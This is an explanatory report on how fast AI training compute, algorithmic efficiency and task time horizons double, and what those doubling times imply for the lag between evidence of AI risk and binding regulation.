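# How fast AI capability doubles, and what that means for the timing of governance

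## What a doubling time is and why it matters for governance lag

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company rules meant to limit the harm AI systems can do. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the main institutional obstacles to managing AI risk. Scholars of technology call it the pacing problem, and *The Moral Check* (2026) traces the idea to work by Collingridge in 1980 and by Marchant and colleagues in 2011. How serious the problem is for AI depends on how long rules take and how fast the technology grows in the meantime. People usually express that growth as a doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows exponentially at the measured rate.

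The European Union's AI Act shows how much AI can change before a law is enforced. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement against general-purpose AI models. Six weeks after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can make such models perform better by using more computation when the models run. As Bengio and colleagues point out, this lets a developer raise a model's capabilities without training a bigger one, which is a problem for any rule that applies only above a set amount of training computation. By February 2026, six months before enforcement, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an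 hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

Two years is not an extreme case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects the US Congress to take several years to act. He has an interest in the matter, since he is arguing for legislation that Anthropic drafted, but he also concedes that slowness is often deliberate and sensible because governments hold grave powers. A legislature that acts before the evidence is in may entrench ineffective measures, though waiting may leave people exposed.

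The governance lag is the time from evidence of a risk to a binding rule or safeguard taking effect. It does not include the time taken to detect the risk. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots, distinguishes delays in observing a change, responding to it, and redistributing the gains and losses.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for size or computation, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear.

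Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Researchers often multiply the two to get effective compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, explains this as the training compute that older methods would have needed to get the same result.

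The time horizon of an AI is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. A two-hour time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it can do.

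In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies that definition to frontier AI. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. To allow comparison with the pace of lawmaking, this report defines hazard as the potential for serious harm at a particular date, given AI's capabilities, how it behaves, who can use it and what defences exist.

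### The arithmetic

Suppose a quantity grows by a factor r every year. After t years it is r^t times its original size, and it has doubled when r^t = 2. Solving for t and converting to months gives the doubling time:

T = 12 ln 2 / ln r

The doubling time in months is about 8.32 divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor. Growth of 2.5 times a year means a doubling time of about 9 months, 3 times a year about 7.6 months, and 5 times a year about 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports growth of 2.5 times a year in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter and 5 times a year in the training compute of frontier language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes a rate of about 3 among the estimates of algorithmic efficiency it collects. Writers on efficiency often use the same formula to quote a halving time, which is the time in which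 the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half.

Growth rates multiply, so combined doubling times are shorter than one might guess. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold and doubles about every 3.1 months.

Over a lag of L months, a quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of

2^(L/T)

The exponent L/T is the number of doublings that occur during the lag. The example below fixes the lag at 24 months and varies only the doubling time.

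| Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings in 24 months | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.4 | about 11 times |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 5.1 | about 34 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 6.7 | about 102 times |

The doubling time falls by roughly half from the top row to the bottom row, but growth before the rule arrives increases more than ninefold because the doubling time is in an exponent. For the same reason, an error in the doubling time matters more when growth is fast. Cutting the 7-month figure by 10% raises growth over the lag from 11 times to 14, or by 30%. The same percentage cut to the 3.6-month figure raises it from 102 times to 170, or by 67%.

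Actual estimates are much less certain than that. When METR (2026) recalculated time horizons with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. That interval implies growth of 23 to 113 times over two years. Even rounding matters. METR gives its longer-run doubling time as 196 days and, in brackets, as 7 months, but 196 days implies growth of about 13 times over two years, while 7 calendar months implies about 11. A claim that AI will be "a hundred times" further on when a law takes effect should therefore include the doubling time it assumes, preferably with the confidence interval.

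Doubling the lag has the same effect on growth as halving the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 12-month lag allows growth of about 10 times, close to what a 24-month lag allows at 7 months. So a government that learned that the doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.6 would have to cut its lag by about half to keep growth during the lag the same. Late detection adds to the lag, and if evidence of a risk arrives six months later, the growth is multiplied by a further 1.8 at the slower rate and 3.2 at the faster one.

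### What the number leaves out

The arithmetic is the same whatever is growing, which makes it easy to misuse. Training compute is an input that developers buy. Algorithmic efficiency describes how well they use it, and a time horizon describes performance on a particular set of tests, mostly in software. A doubling of one does not imply a doubling of another, so it makes little sense to compare a 5-month doubling time for compute with a 7-month one for time horizons and conclude that compute is growing faster in a way that should matter to a regulator.

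Even on a single measure, some doublings can be harder to achieve than others. METR's standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and allowed this relationship to curve. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each step is a factor of ten. They do not challenge the exponential trend itself, but their result implies that equal stretches of it can represent different amounts of progress.

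One of the main contributors to the time-horizon work, writing for METR (2026), cautions that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more labour to fix. The "102 times" in the table could be 102 times as many operations, or 102 times as many minutes of human work per task. It does not mean an AI that is 102 times as capable, and it is not clear what that would mean.

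A lag calculation extends an exponential fit years beyond the measurements it summarises. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. They fitted such a curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. It fitted well, and its inflection point, after which growth slows, fell in June 2025. They did not present this as a forecast, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

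METR objects to S-curves because small changes in the early data produce wildly different ceilings, and later measurements bear this out. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Models from around June 2025 had time horizons of roughly an hour and a half, so an inflection point then implies a ceiling of three or four hours. That plateau did not happen. In January 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and by May it was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The general worry still applies, because growth rates do change. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 rate for two more years would have predicted 36-fold growth, while the later rate gives about sixfold.

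The error can also run the other way, because time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A METR author notes that in the AI Futures timelines model, a prominent forecast, changing the one parameter that controls this effect can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

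A doubling time is meaningful only for a measure with a natural zero, such as operations or minutes. Some measures of AI progress lack one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, into a single score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and states that only differences between scores carry meaning. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a score of 150 would take nearly 11 years to double. If Epoch AI had instead set the same two models at 30 and 50, the yearly gain would still be 14 points, but GPT-5's score would double in about three and a half years.

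This also explains why one chart can show a straight line while another chart of the same period shows a steep exponential. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio still held, a gain of 14 points a year would correspond to 2.8 doublings of the time horizon, or one every 4.3 months. That estimate is only as reliable as the rough correspondence observed at launch.

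Hazard has no agreed unit or natural zero, and there is no reason to assume that it follows any of these curves. An AI that can carry out nine of the ten steps of an attack may be of little use to a novice, and a modest gain that supplies the tenth step could matter more than several earlier doublings. Hazard can also rise when frontier capability does not, for instance when a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so that people can use an existing capability without the company's safeguards. It can fall while capability grows, if defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers would have used or if developers get better at making models refuse. If time horizons grow elevenfold during a governance lag, hazard could therefore grow by much more than that, or hardly at all.

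## Counting the computation used to train AI models

Growth in training compute is the easiest kind of AI growth to define, but it is harder to measure because developers seldom publish how many operations they used. Most of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,000 AI models and includes training compute where Epoch could find or estimate it.

### Estimating a single run

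If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of data it learned from, the calculation is short. For language models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the rule

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training, counting repeats. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which accounts for 2 of the 6. The other 4 come from the backward pass, the step that works out how to adjust every parameter, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so about 290 billion tokens would give Epoch's figure for it, 3 × 10^23 operations.

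Sometimes a developer describes its hardware instead. Then

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is usually 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. A V100 peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 30% utilisation the total is about 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* collects reported values for language models from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, so a poor guess puts the total off by a factor of about two. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, since developers rarely report utilisation.

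Neither formula helps when a company has disclosed almost nothing, so Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores instead. It fits curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the amount of compute at which the curves match the scores of the model in question. In January 2025 Epoch estimated the compute of 11 models this way, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company learns to get higher scores from fewer operations, the method will wrongly suggest that it used more. Epoch tries to limit this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency, but outsiders cannot easily tell how efficient a secret training method is.

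These estimates have wide error bands. Epoch grades each record as confident, likely or speculative, and the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, nine times out of ten. It grades GPT-4 as speculative, so its central estimate of 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations has a 90% range of about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26.

### Fitting the trend

Errors in individual compute estimates matter less when the trend spans several orders of magnitude. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI took the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the growth rate. Epoch AI calculated the confidence interval by refitting the line to many random resamples of the same models, so it reflects scatter between models but not an error that inflates all the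 recent estimates.

Epoch estimated that training compute grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, but a trend that slows to 4.2 times a year after 2018 fitted the data better. Compute for language models grew faster than that until around 2020, when the largest of them caught up with the largest models of any kind, and then grew about fivefold a year. The estimated rate depends on which models are included. Epoch left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the post-2018 rate from 4.2 to 3.3.

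Epoch also checked the rate against later models. With growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 in May 2020, the largest training run would use 1 to 3 × 10^25 operations by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10^25.

Epoch AI currently estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.0 months. For the five largest models at any date, Epoch AI estimates a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

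### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has split the growth into its parts, using models released since 2018 that were in the top ten at release.

| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Doubling time | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69 times (1.50–1.91) | 16 months | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times (1.37–1.71) | 20 months | about 33% |
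| Faster chips | 1.41 times (1.36–1.48) | 24 months | about 27% |

Multiplying these factors gives growth of 3.6 times a year, a little under the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly for the same period, because different models lack different pieces of data. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable figures, so Epoch left it out. Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google trained a notable network on 800 chips in 2016, while Meta used 16,384 much faster ones for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

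A third of the growth therefore came from letting the chips run for longer, and there are good reasons to think this has to stop. A developer that starts a run commits itself to the methods it has that day, and often to the chips. A competitor that starts later gets better ones. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that algorithms and chips together improve exponentially at a rate g. A run of length L has more time to work with if L is larger, but it must also start earlier, with older technology. Its effective compute is proportional to

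L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35 times. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 a year, and the best length 8.6 months. Past that point, a developer loses more from ageing technology than it gains from extra time.

Since 2020, training runs for frontier language models have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that pace, they would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the limit drops below six months, and developers may already have reached it.

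Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* (2025) estimates that training runs will reach their maximum length in March 2029. It assumes a maximum of one year instead of deriving it from the pace of improvement, then projects when the compute used by frontier models will match what their hardware could supply in that time. Epoch gives a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030 in the analysis and a wider one of 2026 to 2036 in the overview. The central dates of the two calculations differ by nearly two years, mostly because one limits runs to about nine months and the other to twelve. The nine-month limit is better justified, though a company that expects slow progress, or has no newer chips on the way, could reasonably train for longer.

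Without the factor of 1.4, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Over a governance lag of two years, it would grow 13-fold instead of 25-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. They can spread a training run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, or build larger sites, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

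### The supply of chips

The number of chips in the world eventually limits how fast developers can add them. Chip sales, measured in computing power, have grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They grew sixfold in 2023, but that was a one-off surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's accounts include sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin.

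The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Together, these account for the 2.5, since 1.7 times 1.49 is about 2.5.

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips if developers train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Longer runs explained much of the gap up to 2025. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the computing power used in frontier runs was growing 2.4 times a year, barely faster than the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which was growing 2.3 times a year. A subset of 19 models gave a higher estimate of 3.2, but its uncertainty interval included 2.4. Developers can also concentrate more of the world's chips in one place. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August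 2024, faster than chip sales have grown.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much room frontier labs have to increase their share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had only about 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of that year. In Epoch's illustration, they start at 20% and their computing power keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

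That may be generous. Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch has measured, and if both trends continued, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world in under four years. They would have to slow down well before then, or the whole industry would have to speed up. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth beyond that point would require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. These figures cover all of a company's computing, including experiments and serving customers, so the computation used for a single training run could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the company's chips.

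### Anthropic's disclosure

In May 2026, Epoch acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, the models for which the trend matters most. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

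Extending the fivefold trend for three years from Gemini Ultra gives about 6 × 10^27 operations for the largest models of December 2026. A typical Claude model used less than a sixtieth of that. A shortage of chips cannot be the reason, because Epoch believes Anthropic had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a million of them at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in three days.

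The trend and Kaplan's statement conflict less than they seem to, because the trend describes the largest runs and the statement covers "most" Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, partly based on what Anthropic charges for them, and now thinks that is too high. Under Epoch's grading, an error of a factor of three or four would be unremarkable for a single model. But if outsiders overestimate the computation for most of the recent models, the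 errors no longer cancel out.

Suppose the trend of fivefold growth a year held through the end of 2024, but the largest models two years later used a third of the compute it predicts. Growth over those two years would be 2.9 times a year, a doubling time of about 8 months. If they used a tenth, growth would be 1.6 times a year and the doubling time 18 months. Average growth since mid-2020 would change much less, falling to about 4.2 times a year in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

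The long-run figure is therefore fairly reliable, but the recent one is not. Some evidence suggests that the trend continued into 2025. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, released that July, used about ten times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, which implies growth of 4.3 times a year. For 2026, public data are not enough to tell whether compute for the largest training runs continued to grow fivefold or slowed markedly. Kaplan gave an upper bound for most models, not a figure for each, and one company's practice may not be typical. Any slowdown could also be temporary. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

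### What the count leaves out

Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into these records. Epoch's main figure covers pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and Epoch records later fine-tuning in a separate column. The split hardly mattered when the later stages were small, but they no longer are. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, shows this with figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Counting only pretraining would leave out most of what separates them.

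Epoch also counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, though 8-bit operations are less precise and much faster to run. Nesov notes that Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, compared with twice as many on older chips. A company that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit operations could therefore report a big jump in compute without a matching gain in training results.

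Training totals leave out the computation used to run a model, which matters more now that reasoning models are common. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised this problem early in 2025. The paper also suggested that pretraining might be hitting a wall, which did not happen, but its concern about reasoning has held up. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which training totals don't include, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

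A company also uses a lot of compute on experiments, failed runs and generating training data before the final run begins. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, which would cover some of this use. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though single runs have become a poor guide to how much a company uses.

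Finally, a count of training operations leaves out algorithmic efficiency, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent gains. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. Its models would then keep improving even though its training compute had stopped growing.

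## Inferring gains in algorithmic efficiency

Researchers cannot measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer gains from the improvement in model performance that added compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain. Any error in measuring performance or compute therefore carries over into the efficiency estimate. Outsiders' estimates of training compute for recent models are often wrong by a factor of three or more, so estimates of efficiency are at least that uncertain.

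In an early measurement of algorithmic efficiency, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image classifiers. Their paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Estimates for large language models mostly rely on published results, because repeating the training runs would be very expensive.

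### The historical baseline

The figure that most later work starts from is a halving of the required compute about every 8 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, derived it from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Their measure of performance was loss, or how badly a model predicts text, on passages from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They fitted a scaling law, a formula relating loss to a model's size and the amount of data it learned from, and added time to it:

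L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. The exponents α and β describe how much a larger model and more data help. The rates a and b describe how much better methods shrink the two error terms each year when N and D stay the same.

After t years, a model with N parameters performs like an older one with N × e^(at/α) parameters. Effective model size therefore doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and effective data every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to model size times data, so the two growth rates add. If effective size and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

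Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or grows about 2.7 times a year. They tried around 90 versions of their formula and tested how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. The ten best versions gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months.

The reported uncertainty differs between versions of the paper. The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract that Ho and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is much wider even though a 90% interval should be narrower. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho listed the result as 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times. Converted to months, this matches the NeurIPS interval, but with a different confidence level. Ho explains that the team recalculated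 the interval with updated data, so the wide interval is the one to use. The range of 2 to 6 times a year that Bengio and colleagues quote corresponds to the preprint's narrower interval.

Even the wide interval assumes that the formula is right. The formula treats all developers at a given date as having equally good methods, which they do not. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from methods to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill suspects a larger error in the opposite direction, because the fitted exponent for data is only about 0.04, far below the values measured in experiments with fixed algorithms. The rate of progress is b divided by that exponent, so an exponent that is too small makes the rate too high,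 by a factor of about nine in Whitfill's first-pass estimate.

A correction that large would lengthen an 8-month halving time to six years. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating. But direct comparisons suggest faster progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies efficiency gains of 2 to 5 times a year.

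### Later estimates

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running models rather than training them. They multiplied each model's price per token, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science questions and competition mathematics. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for some of that fall. To adjust for both, the team looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and whose markups should therefore be small, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Their software engineering data consist of 21 prices for 19 models and are compatible with no progress.

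Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went back to training compute but replaced text prediction with benchmark scores. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of a model's methods. The constant k says how much capability a given proportional increase in compute buys. They estimated it from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier. A developer with unchanged methods would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, as much compute each year to keep up.

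The estimate of 6 times a year depends heavily on k, which was estimated from twelve models. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4 times a year, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute raised capability less in LLaMA 3.1, so the formula attributes more of the total gain to methods. Allowing for statistical error within each family, the range is 1 to 50 times a year.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute, and fitted a line to those records. At the median level, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year between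 2023 and 2025. An average weighted by how much Scher trusted each level gave 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which shows how little data some of the lines had. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| Estimate | What falls over time | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | about 3 times | 8 months |
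| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score, after hardware prices | about 3 times | 7.6 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a fixed capability, from models at the frontier | about 6 times | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Least training compute that has reached a fixed score | 16 to 60 times | 2.9 to 2 months |

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

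Scher's figure describes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain in the best models' capability that comes from better methods when compute stays the same. Catch-up progress is easier to observe because estimating it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how capable a model would be if it were trained with today's compute but the methods of, say, 2020, and nobody has trained that model.

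Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know that the capability is achievable and often have some idea of how the leader got there. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation also does little for a developer that wants to go beyond the best existing model, because there is no better model to learn from. *A Rosetta Stone* therefore drops distilled models where it can identify them, while Scher keeps them, and each choice makes sense for what is being measured.

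Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on how efficient the first developer to reach each capability level was. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61 times in the compute that developers need to reach the same capability. If an inefficient developer sets a record, the next model to match it will look like a breakthrough. In Scher's example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from one week's improvement in methods.

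Finally, some of the apparent savings in training are offset by higher running costs. As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one, a reasoning model released seven and a half months later, scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run because it needed many more tokens to reach its answers.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving Scher's result. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thinks the estimate is too high, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data and reasoning models shift compute from training to use, but also thinks 3 times a year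 is too low for catch-up. They ended up with similar forecasts of how much the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall in the year to September 2026, with Scher predicting a 20-fold fall and Shah about 13-fold.

The median of 16 is easier to defend than the headline figure of 60 because a few extreme levels barely affect it. Both figures help estimate how soon a capability spreads to developers with less compute, but they don't measure how fast the best models improve.

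### Gains that appear only at large scale

If efficiency has tripled every year since the early 2010s, the total gain is very large. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold gain by 2023, though they point out that their data contain no observed gain of even 10,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions could have produced the implied gain.

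They began with ablation experiments on a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In these experiments, a researcher removes or replaces one component at a time and measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76 and left a 290-fold gap.

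The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, and extrapolating it to 2023 levels of compute gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data, contributes a factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these gives a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose value depends on compute.

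Measured efficiency can therefore rise for years without anyone inventing anything. On the historical compute trend, which the paper puts at 4.1 times a year, a modern transformer becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, simply because it is getting larger. This means its advantage roughly doubles each time compute increases tenfold. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same series of mixture-of-experts models has a constant twofold advantage.

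Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how fast algorithmic efficiency would have improved without the growth in compute, using the first version of the Gundlach paper, whose totals were larger. Between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it did, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

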